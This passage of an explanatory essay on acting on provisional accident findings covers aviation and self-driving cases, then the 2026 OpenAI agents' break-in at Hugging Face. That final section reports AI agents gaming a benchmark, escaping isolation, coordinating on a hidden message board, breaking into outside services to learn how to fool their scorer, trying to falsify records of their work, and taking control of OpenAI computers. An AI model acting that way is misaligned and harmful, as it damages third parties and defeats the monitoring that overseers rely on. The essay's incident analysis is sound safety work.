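The crew warning is a *robust change*, meaning it reduces risk under several of the candidate explanations. Its benefit rises from the earlier $3 million to $6.3 million when the other explanations are included. The two-second limit is also robust, but less so. Its benefit would be $2.4 million under the water explanation alone, which is less than it costs, but including the sensor explanation raises the benefit above the cost.

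Making one change can reduce the benefit of the others. Once the warning has removed part of the risk, the two-second limit would prevent another $2.9 million of harm and new sensors $1.9 million, in each case slightly less than the change would cost. The manufacturer could send the warning now and keep the other two changes ready until the bench test. A company designing a new aircraft might still adopt the two-second limit immediately, since it would have no existing fleet to modify.

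A robust change often removes less of the risk than a fix aimed at the true cause. In the table, the warning removes at most half of the risk, while the sensor and valve changes each remove 90% if they address the true cause. The team may therefore need a more specific fix after the final report.

The team can find robust changes more easily by looking for a step that all the explanations share. The jet needed more runway than the crew had allowed for, whatever delayed its brakes. The revised MAX software contains both kinds of change. Matthew Kiefer, who served on an independent board reviewing it, told the House Transportation Committee that MCAS would now compare two sensors, and that the automatic trim would shut off if their readings differed by more than 5.5 degrees. This deals with the false reading that set off both accidents.

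Boeing also limited how far the automatic system could push the nose down, and had the flight computers check each other's trim commands. These protections would still help if a bad command came from something other than a sensor. They may not have been part of the quick repair Boeing was promising in November 2018, because the FAA says testing in 2019 led to a broader review and more extensive design changes. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that reviewers eventually identified seven safety issues that played a role in the accidents.

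### The 787 battery and the Air France speed probes

In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan, and the FAA grounded the U.S. fleet of 787s. In each case, a lithium-ion cell had overheated and the heat had spread to the cells around it. Engineers could think of several reasons why the first cell in each battery might have failed, including a manufacturing defect, but could not tell which was right.

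Boeing redesigned the battery anyway. It tightened the checks on new cells and narrowed the charging range, which might prevent some failures. It also put more insulation between the cells to keep heat from spreading, and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a tube to carry gases out of the aircraft. Boeing could choose the insulation and the box without knowing why a cell had failed, since every explanation on the list involved an overheating cell. The FAA approved the design that April.

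The NTSB finished its investigation in November 2014. It found that a short circuit inside a cell had started the Boston fire, but could not establish what had caused the short. It faulted Boeing for not designing the battery to withstand the worst effects of such a failure, and the FAA for not noticing. If Boeing had waited to learn what caused the short before changing the battery, the 787 might never have flown again. In January 2014, ten months before the investigation ended, a cell failed in a redesigned battery on a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Tokyo, and the damage did not spread through the battery.

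Most of the Comet modifications targeted particular suspected causes, whereas Boeing's steel box protected the aircraft even if the real cause was not on the list, as long as the trouble started inside the battery. The remains of the two batteries gave good reason to think it had. Boeing could also test the box by deliberately making cells fail inside it.

The response to Air France flight 447 was less complete. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Searle notes that it took nearly two years just to find the wreckage. But automatic maintenance messages the aircraft sent in its last minutes showed that its airspeed readings had disagreed. Ice crystals had caused similar trouble on earlier flights by blocking the probes that measure airspeed.

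Air France had already begun replacing that model of probe because of those incidents, and it finished within about two weeks of the crash. At the end of August, Europe's aviation regulator prohibited the old model on A330s and A340s and required at least two of each aircraft's three probes to come from a different manufacturer. The regulator thought Air France's replacement model was better than the old one but had not yet proved as resistant to high-altitude ice as the other manufacturer's probes. Airlines had installed the replacement in a hurry, and it needed revision within three months.

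Replacing the probes was a sound decision by the rule. The maintenance messages and earlier incidents made p fairly high, and the parts were cheap compared with another accident. The French investigators' final report in 2012 supported the hypothesis, concluding that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes and that the autopilot had then disconnected. But the false readings lasted only about a minute. The pilots had put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift, and never recovered.

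So p was high, but e was lower than it might have seemed in 2009. Better probes make a crew less likely to lose its airspeed readings, but they do not help a crew that has already lost them. Training pilots to fly without reliable airspeed also helps when insects or a forgotten cover block a probe. The investigators recommended better training in manual flying and stalls, and Searle credits them with changes to aircraft components, pilot training and flight recorders. If airlines had relied on the new probes alone, they might have neglected that training.

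### Near misses over Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter collided with a regional airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Six weeks later, on 11 March, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations. It asked the FAA to permanently ban helicopters from a stretch of their route along the Potomac whenever aircraft were using the runway approach that crossed it, and to provide another route for those times.

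Investigators knew that a helicopter at the 200-foot height limit could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, although they did not yet know why the helicopter had been flying above that limit or what its crew had seen. They also had records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

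The records show 85 very close encounters in 39 months, more than two a month, which made it hard to argue that the crash was a freak event. They do not give the probability of a collision, because nobody knows exactly how many such encounters there are for each accident. Like the 787's steel box, the recommendation did not depend on knowing the cause. Keeping helicopters off the route at those times would have prevented the collision whether the cause was a faulty altimeter, a misunderstood radio call or a crew looking at the wrong aircraft.

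The FAA had already restricted helicopters there temporarily. The NTSB's request for an alternative route addressed part of the risk created by that restriction, since police, medical and military helicopters still had to get through, and sending them elsewhere without a plan could have created new conflicts.

The NTSB adopted its final conclusions on 27 January 2026. Its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The early recommendations had therefore addressed the right hazard.

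The two urgent recommendations covered only a small part of what investigators eventually thought necessary. AVweb's *NTSB DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable* counts 48 new recommendations and AIN counts 50, perhaps because AIN includes the two urgent ones. The later recommendations went beyond one stretch of river to cover helicopter route design in general and air traffic control procedures. AeroXplorer's *100% 防げた* quotes a further part of the probable cause, the FAA's "failure to regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data". The near misses that supported the urgent recommendations could have supported the same change before the collision.

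### Fixes that add hazards or outlast their purpose

Engineers can easily underestimate h because they tend to study a fix in the situation it was meant for. MCAS was itself a fix, which Werfelman describes as a feature Boeing added to improve the MAX's stability in manual flight when the nose was high. A false sensor reading made it push the nose down when no correction was needed.

Cockpit doors are another example. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines installed reinforced doors that the crew could lock from inside. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep his captain out and flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone aboard. The designers were protecting the cockpit from passengers, but the lock also worked against a pilot trying to get back in. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they contributed to.

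A team can look for these hazards by asking what the change will do if the hypothesis is wrong, if the new part fails, or if someone uses it in an unexpected way. The board that reviewed the MAX software did some of this. Its members flew a simulator with the old software, with the new software, and with MCAS disabled. The test without MCAS mattered because the revised aircraft would switch MCAS off when its sensors disagreed.

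Interim measures can also stay in force because nobody has the job of ending them. Suppose the invented jet's final report confirms the water explanation, and repairs to runway drains cut the number of accidents expected over 18 months from 0.1 to 0.01. The crew warning would then prevent about $0.75 million of harm in that time but still cost $1.5 million. Airlines may keep carrying lighter loads for years because the warning is in the manual and deleting it feels dangerous.

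An unexamined measure can be too weak as well as too costly. The FAA meant its MAX directive as a stopgap until new software arrived. Boeing originally estimated that this would take six weeks, but the FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020, two years after the directive. Without the second crash, airlines might have relied on the directive for much of that time while the fleet grew.

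European regulators responded better to the Germanwings crash. Three days after it, they advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 they reviewed the advice and let each airline decide for itself after assessing the risks. When a team adopts an interim measure, it can build in the same kind of review by assigning an owner and an expiry date and recording the values of p, e, n, L, C and h that it used. On that date the owner reapplies the rule, and the measure continues only if it still passes. The owner should do this sooner if the fleet grows or the permanent fix is late.

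## Publishing provisional lessons and revising them

A team that changes a design before the final report usually has to explain the change to people such as the crews who must follow a new procedure. Those people repeat the explanation to others who never see the evidence. AECL, for example, made a confident claim to hospitals about the Therac-25's repair but admitted its doubts to the FDA.

### Wording a lesson so that nobody takes it for a finding

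In the invented overrun, a second manufacturer decided that no single signal should hold its aircraft's brakes off for more than two seconds. Sixty days after the accident, it might send its airline customers this notice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is known | Brake pressure stayed at zero for six seconds after touchdown, according to the investigators' preliminary report |
| What is assumed | Either the wheels skated on standing water or a sensor failed to register that they were spinning. Investigators have not said which, and the cause may be something else |
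| What was changed | No single signal can now hold the brakes off for more than two seconds |
| What would reverse it | Evidence that a hydraulic valve stuck, or a test in which the two-second limit locks the wheels |
| Next review | Day 90, or when investigators next publish something |

The notice has separate entries for the observation and the explanation, as in the engineers' own record of hypotheses. Anyone who finds the notice two years later can also see from the review date that it is probably out of date.

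Most people will remember or quote only one sentence of the notice, so that sentence has to be accurate by itself. A press office might write:

*A faulty wheel-speed sensor disabled the brakes, and our new software stops this from happening again.*

This turns a hypothesis into a cause and promises a result that nobody has tested. An acceptable version is:

*Investigators have not yet explained why the brakes came on late, but our new software should help if a sensor failed or the wheels skated on water.*

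The second version is hardly longer, and a journalist can't easily shorten it into a claim about the cause. It also helps to avoid the terms "finding" and "root cause" until the investigators have reached a conclusion.

Crews may reasonably want clear orders, so uncertainty should be stated in the reason for an instruction, not in the instruction itself. "Allow an extra 350 metres on wet runways" can be a firm instruction even though nobody knows why the brakes were late.

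### What people inside an investigation may say

An outside engineer can publish a notice like this freely, but people who learn about an accident by taking part in the investigation have to follow its disclosure rules.

Besides the investigators' analysis and draft report, Annex 13 protects cockpit voice recordings, statements to investigators, medical details, and air traffic control recordings. A state may release these for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. ICAO's reason is that people may stop talking openly to investigators if their statements are used elsewhere. States must never let the public hear the cockpit audio.

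These restrictions still allow investigators to speak publicly. When an accident attracts heavy public attention, ICAO recommends that they release relevant facts within days, partly to keep public information accurate.

In the United States, the NTSB admits companies and agencies to an investigation as *parties* because it needs their technical knowledge. The rules are in Part 831 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (NTSB, 2022). FindLaw's copy of the disclosure rule, current to January 2025, matches that version. Only the FAA has a right to take part. A party's representatives can't be lawyers or work for insurers, and they certify on the NTSB party form that they are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation.

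Section 831.13 bars parties from releasing information they obtain during an investigation until the NTSB has made it public. But a party may pass the information to people in its own organisation who need it to deal with a safety issue, including by preventive or remedial action. If they plan an improvement as a result, the party must tell the investigator-in-charge before making it, though the rule does not require permission.

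Under NTSB rules, a brake manufacturer's representative who learns from the wreckage that a valve sticks when cold can tell the valve's designers that day, but needs the investigator-in-charge's approval to tell airlines or another company that uses the valve. The rules specifically cover written directives to employees and updates to customers. If the manufacturer has its own theory of the cause, it can submit proposed findings to the NTSB.

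The exception used to be harder to rely on. The wording in NTSB (2014) let parties relay information to their organisations for prevention, but the next sentence required approval before they told employees who were not party representatives. When the NTSB proposed new rules in 2014, it recorded that the airlines' trade association, A4A, had asked for clearer exceptions. The current text dates from 2017. NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, revised in August 2024, still quotes the old version, so an engineer should check the regulation itself.

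Under the same guidance, a manufacturer may announce a design change before the NTSB has determined the cause, if it coordinates with the NTSB, describes the safety issue and doesn't blame the accident on that issue. The manufacturer may not insist that its equipment played no harmful part, or suggest that the crew acted wrongly. The NTSB's rule of thumb is that a company can usually still say whatever it could have said the day before the accident.

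### Tesla's removal as a party

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot hit a concrete highway divider in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. About a week later Tesla, which was a party to the NTSB's investigation, published information from the car's logs. It said that Autopilot had been on, that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the six seconds before the crash, and that the driver had had a clear view of the divider for about five seconds and 150 metres. In April Tesla told reporters that the crash could only have happened if the driver was not paying attention.

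On 12 April the NTSB announced that it had revoked Tesla's party status. It said Tesla had broken the party agreement by releasing information the NTSB had not yet checked, and that incomplete releases encourage speculation and wrong assumptions about the cause. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw because the agreement would have stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot for more than a year, which it thought was bad for safety. It also accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety.

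Tesla's six-second figure was correct but misleadingly selective. The NTSB's preliminary report in June added that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. It also showed that the car had steered left on Autopilot as it approached the divider and sped up from 62 to about 71 miles an hour in the last three seconds. In 2020 the NTSB's probable cause included Autopilot's steering as well as the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and his overreliance on Autopilot. People who read only Tesla's account in March 2018 would have learned about the driver's part but nothing about the steering.

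Tesla's argument about public safety would be stronger if the company had used its early release to warn other owners. It could have asked the NTSB to approve a notice that Autopilot might steer towards a divider where a lane splits. Instead, it published facts that mainly supported its defence of Autopilot.

Removing a party also hurts the investigation, because it loses the help of the company's engineers. The NTSB can still subpoena evidence, but that is a poor substitute for willing people who know how the product works.

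### When silence is worth its cost

The best argument against publishing before the final report is fairness to the people accused. The Mountain View driver and the Air India captain both died, so neither could answer the accusations against him, which came from Tesla in the driver's case and from sources in the captain's. A living suspect may face a jury that has already heard the accusation.

US law keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages, but the facts that parties learn may eventually be used in court. A company therefore has a reason to publish whatever helps its defence and hide the rest. If one party does this, the others will want to reply, and engineers who were sharing evidence may become more guarded. Early publicity can also affect what witnesses remember.

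Silence about a hazard endangers people who are still using the product, because they can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard about. Between the two 737 MAX crashes, crews had to rely on a directive that did not mention MCAS.

These arguments mostly concern different information. Fairness is a reason to withhold recordings, theories of blame and claims about a person's conduct. A warning usually needs to describe only the hazardous condition and what to do about it. When this information can be separated from the rest, an early warning seems clearly right, and the NTSB's internal exception is a sensible minimum. However, a party still needs approval to warn anyone outside its own organisation. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations itself, but its investigators may not recognise the danger as quickly as the manufacturer does.

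Sometimes a company can't describe a hazard without identifying the person involved. A warning that test drivers are watching television at work would point to one driver, even if it didn't name her. The company can still tighten supervision immediately and explain the reason later.

### Marking each lesson when the final report arrives

Someone should then mark each published lesson against the findings. A lesson is *confirmed* if the findings support it, *narrowed* if they support it only in part or in fewer situations, and *refuted* if they contradict it. If the investigators reached no finding on the point, the lesson is *not addressed*. It remains provisional and needs a new review date, though teams may be tempted to count it as confirmed because nobody contradicted it.

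The team also has to find every design change that relied on the lesson and reconsider it with the new evidence. A change may be worth keeping even if the lesson is refuted. For example, the two-second brake limit would still protect against a failed sensor on a future flight, even if the sensors worked on the night of the overrun.

The revised notice should go to everyone who received the first, and it should still show the old wording and its date. INSAG-7 was similarly open about withdrawing particular claims made in its predecessor. If the team silently replaces the old text, people who acted on it won't know that they need to check their work.

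### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Twenty months later, the NTSB adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

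By then, the public had several accounts. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the video showed Herzberg coming out of the shadows into the road. She thought neither a human nor a computer could easily have avoided Herzberg. In May, two people briefed on the matter told The Information, a technology news site, that Uber blamed software that had detected Herzberg but decided not to react. The NTSB's preliminary report followed later that month.

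| Account | Software | Operator | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police chief, March 2018 | Would have struggled to avoid the crash | Would have struggled too, though charges were possible | Probably not at fault |
| The Information, May 2018 | Detected Herzberg but ignored her, because Uber had tuned it to avoid false alarms | Not the focus | Had chosen the tuning |
| Preliminary report, May 2018 | Detected her about 6 seconds before impact and called for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds, but Uber had not enabled it | Said she was watching the car's display | Relied on the operator, and had disabled Volvo's automatic braking |
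| Uber's changes, by December 2018 | Better path prediction, emergency braking, Volvo's system left on | Two people in each car, with a camera checking the driver's attention | New safety department |
| Final report, November 2019 | Detected her at 5.6 seconds but never predicted her path correctly | Was streaming a television show | Had an inadequate safety culture |

Moir seems to have trusted the video too much. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the road considerably brighter than it looked on camera. Four days after the crash, Moir's own officers put a colleague in dark clothes at the edge of the road with a bicycle. The driver of the same Volvo, who was going 5 miles an hour and knew where to look, could see her from 637 feet away. The test therefore shows how far away she could be seen in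 that lighting, not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her. Allowing for the curve in the road, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and avoid the crash.

The Information was right that the software had detected Herzberg, but the reason it did not react was more complicated. This is a shortened version of the timeline that investigators built from the car's data:

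| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, again stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane |
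| 1.5 | 44 | Reclassified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

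Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms, so The Information's explanation does fit the last 1.2 seconds. After the pause, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. The preliminary report had repeated Uber's simpler account, that emergency braking was not enabled and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report shows that the system had both functions, but in this crash it alerted the operator too late to help and never braked hard.

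A rough calculation suggests that without the pause the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 miles an hour, instead of 39. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7. Larger reductions in speed had to come from predicting her path earlier. An engineer who had read only the May accounts might have removed the pause and considered the problem solved.

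Uber made both changes. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and in Uber's simulation of the crash it braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Uber ran this test itself, on the crash that had prompted the fix, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations.

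The case for leaving Volvo's automatic braking on is stronger. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the rest. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber had disabled the system partly because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber solved this by changing the frequency of its radars.

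The operator had told investigators that she was looking at the car's display. In June 2018 Tempe police released records showing that a television show had been streaming on her phone, and the NTSB later confirmed that it had streamed for the whole trip. The display's data showed that she had not touched it in the moments before the crash. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone.

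The final report also explained how Uber had let this happen. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked those of the operator in the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy. It had no safety division and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risk of road tests.

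Investigators published many of the underlying facts about two weeks before the board met to decide the cause. KPBS (2019) called them the NTSB's "conclusions", although the board had not yet adopted any findings. On 19 November the board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause in the first half of its statement. The second half listed contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight. In its six recommendations, the board asked federal and state authorities to review companies' testing plans, and Uber to finish building its safety management system. It addressed none of them to test drivers.

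The early lessons can now be marked:

| Early lesson | Mark | What to do with changes based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have avoided the crash (police chief) | Refuted | Reopen any decision to change nothing |
| The software ignored her to avoid false alarms (The Information) | Narrowed | Keep the braking changes, but fix path prediction too |
| Test cars should keep their factory emergency braking (preliminary report) | Confirmed | Leave Volvo's system on |
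| The car's display distracted the operator (her own account) | Refuted | Don't rely on a simpler display to keep operators attentive |
| Test drivers need better protection from fatigue (Uber's new policy) | Refuted as a cause of this crash | Judge the policy on its general merits |
| The median's brick path encouraged people to cross (the city's changes) | Not addressed | Treat the changes as a cheap precaution |

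The city had replaced the path with rocks, but investigators could not determine how Herzberg reached the median and made no finding about the path. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second pause, but it had also limited testing to 25 miles an hour, and the fatal crash happened at 39. If Uber raised that limit, it would have to test for false alarms again.

For other developers, the most useful lesson was probably to keep the record of an object's past positions when the software reclassifies it. Uber had made this change by the end of 2018, but the NTSB did not publish it until November 2019. Under the NTSB's guidance for manufacturers, Uber could have asked to announce the change earlier, in a sentence such as "Our software now keeps an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object." This sentence doesn't mention Herzberg or the operator, or give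 a cause for the crash, and an engineer at another company could have checked for the same flaw the same day.

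## Early and later accounts of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In Tempe, the NTSB could correct the early accounts because it had the car's data. After an *AI incident*, an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes or nearly causes harm, the company that built the system usually holds most of the evidence and chooses what to publish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of an AI model that works on a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI publicly explained the agents' goal one day after linking them to the attack. Five weeks later, outside researchers who had examined the agents' reasoning gave a different explanation.

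### The accounts in order

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. An agent proves that it got in by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test so that it could measure the full extent of its models' abilities. It still intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

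Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings on 21 July and updated the page a week later. The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's much longer technical report. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

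| Date | Source | Main claims | Evidence | Added or revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials | Its own log of more than 17,000 events | First account. Gave no motive and did not know which model was involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models did it, to get test solutions. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" | An internal investigation, with no logs or transcripts published | Named the models and gave a motive |
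| 28 July | OpenAI, first update | The second model was a research prototype never meant for release. Agents also got into four accounts on other services | The continuing review | Clarified "pre-release" and lengthened the list of outside services |
| 29 July | OpenAI, second update | The security company CrowdStrike was checking its account, and METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour | None needed | Nothing new about the cause |
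| 26 August | OpenAI, technical report | The research model drove most of the attack. Agents had shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and staff had seen early signs | System logs, and a review of the models' reasoning in millions of runs | Added the agents' cooperation, the missed signs and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Revised the motive |

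Hugging Face was right that AI agents had run the attack from start to finish. It was wrong about the model, which it thought was either a commercial model tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one without restrictions, but it presented this as an open question, so the mistake did little harm. When its staff sent the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the staff had to use a downloadable model on their own computers. Hugging Face advised other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. That advice holds whoever the attacker was, because it is based on the problem Hugging Face's staff had in analyzing the logs.

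OpenAI's description of the second model changed more. The July post gave the impression that a stronger successor to GPT-5.6 Sol was about to go on sale. According to the technical report, the model was comparable in size to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The two descriptions are compatible, since a model can be stronger without being larger. But the earlier one mostly suggests that the model was too capable for the environment it was running in, while the later one raises the question of what its training had encouraged.

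The July post also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true, but the alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days after it had told the public. OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems. The August report described these earlier events, and Axios covered them in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

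On 28 July OpenAI also said it knew of no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. By then it knew that on 19 July agents had gained administrator control of a group of its own research computers. OpenAI may have meant only harm to other companies, but a reader could easily have taken the statement to cover OpenAI's own systems too. The same update said OpenAI had deactivated the research model, but the next day it shut down another version from the same family.

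### What the agents wanted

The July post said that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". By the following week, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* had stated as fact that the models hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark.

Wijk and colleagues found a less direct reason for the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible because the target program can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. They then read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flags. They hoped to learn enough about the scorer to fool it, and some thought Hugging Face might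 hold records of earlier tests that would help.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer that checked more than the flag, but OpenAI's scorer checked only that. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

To find out why agents joined the attack, the researchers had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

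| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
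| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 means little by itself. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both reasons, since the two counts add up to 186. The 89 also includes agents that wanted other agents' records for purposes other than copying a solution, such as seeing what the scorer had accepted.

The better evidence is the AI model's judgement of each agent's main reason, which was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers warn that these two motives were often hard to separate, and that they did not have time to inspect the labels in detail. If 15 of the 60 belonged in the other group, the two groups would be about equal. The model that made the judgements was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading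 about.

The sample is also limited because the attack was already under way by that hour. Agents had become interested in Hugging Face at least three days earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were already trying to fetch test material from the platform on 8 July. The next day, one agent noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked the others for login details that might open it. OpenAI describes agents searching for solutions on other companies' services at about this time. A few agents may therefore have first looked for answers, and hundreds may have joined later because they cared about the scorer. This is consistent with the evidence, but neither report establishes it.

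The two August accounts still differ in emphasis. The technical report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", much as OpenAI had said in July. OpenAI's summary calls this a primary driver of the incident, but adds that, because of the imagined scorer, many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. OpenAI drew on the outside inquiry for its report, but the outside researchers did not see that report before publication, so the two groups could not resolve the difference in print.

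By the labels used for the Tempe lessons, OpenAI's first explanation is *narrowed*. Its broad claim that the agents were trying to pass a test has held up well, and nobody has found that they were seeking money, revenge or damage to Hugging Face. Looking for a solution and looking for the scorer's rules are both ways to pass, so to that extent the August work refines the July account.

But it corrects the account of what most of the agents wanted. Many were already confident that their task had no solution, and many had the flag. OpenAI's figures fit this. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task may still be solvable, but agents with ordinary tasks seem to have needed the board much less.

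The description of the agents as "hyperfocused" has turned out to be the least accurate part of the early account. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing. Some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the swarm. A few refused to join because they thought the attack was unethical, which contradicts the idea that the models would do anything for a score.

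An engineer at another company who believed the July account would have made sure that the answers to their tests were not on the internet. That precaution is sensible, but it would not have stopped agents that already had the flag and were worried about the scorer. The August account suggests removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to report them.

OpenAI had good reason to publish quickly in July, since other companies needed to know what such agents could do, and it labelled its findings preliminary. But it had linked the agents to the attack only the day before, and the full record of their reasoning was in transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The phrase "All evidence suggests" rules out any other hypothesis. OpenAI could instead have written a sentence that would have needed no correction in August: "The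 agents seem to have been trying to pass the test, and we don't yet know what they hoped to find at Hugging Face."

### Which measures depended on the motive

OpenAI could contain the agents without knowing what they wanted. On 20 July it stopped the tests and cut most of the network access from the systems where agents ran. Most of the measures it announced the next day were also for containment. It described changes to training only in general terms until August, by which time it had studied how the behaviour arose.

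| Measure | Does it depend on the motive? |
|---|---|
| Stop the test, restrict network access and isolate agents more strictly | No. It limits what any agent can reach |
| Lock away the research model and stop training it | No |
| Report the software flaws to the vendor | No. Other attackers could use the same flaws |
| Monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and pause activity that looks dangerous | Hardly. The monitor has to recognise the behaviour, but not the reason for it |
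| Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Partly. It helps if impossible tasks drove the agents, but less if they were following others |
| Train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | Yes. It helps only to the extent that other agents influenced them |
| Grade how an agent did a task, as well as whether it succeeded | Yes. It could help or backfire |

The first four changes are robust, so OpenAI could adopt them while the motive was still a hypothesis. The last one depends more on the motive. If agents cheat to get answers, a grader that examines their methods should discourage them. But these agents attacked Hugging Face, and tried to falsify the records of their own work, because they thought a grader would examine their methods. More graders of that kind might give a stuck agent another reason to study the grader. OpenAI's plan may avoid this, because the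 same graders are supposed to reward an agent for saying that a task is broken. An engineer who adopted the graders without that reward would be taking a bigger risk.

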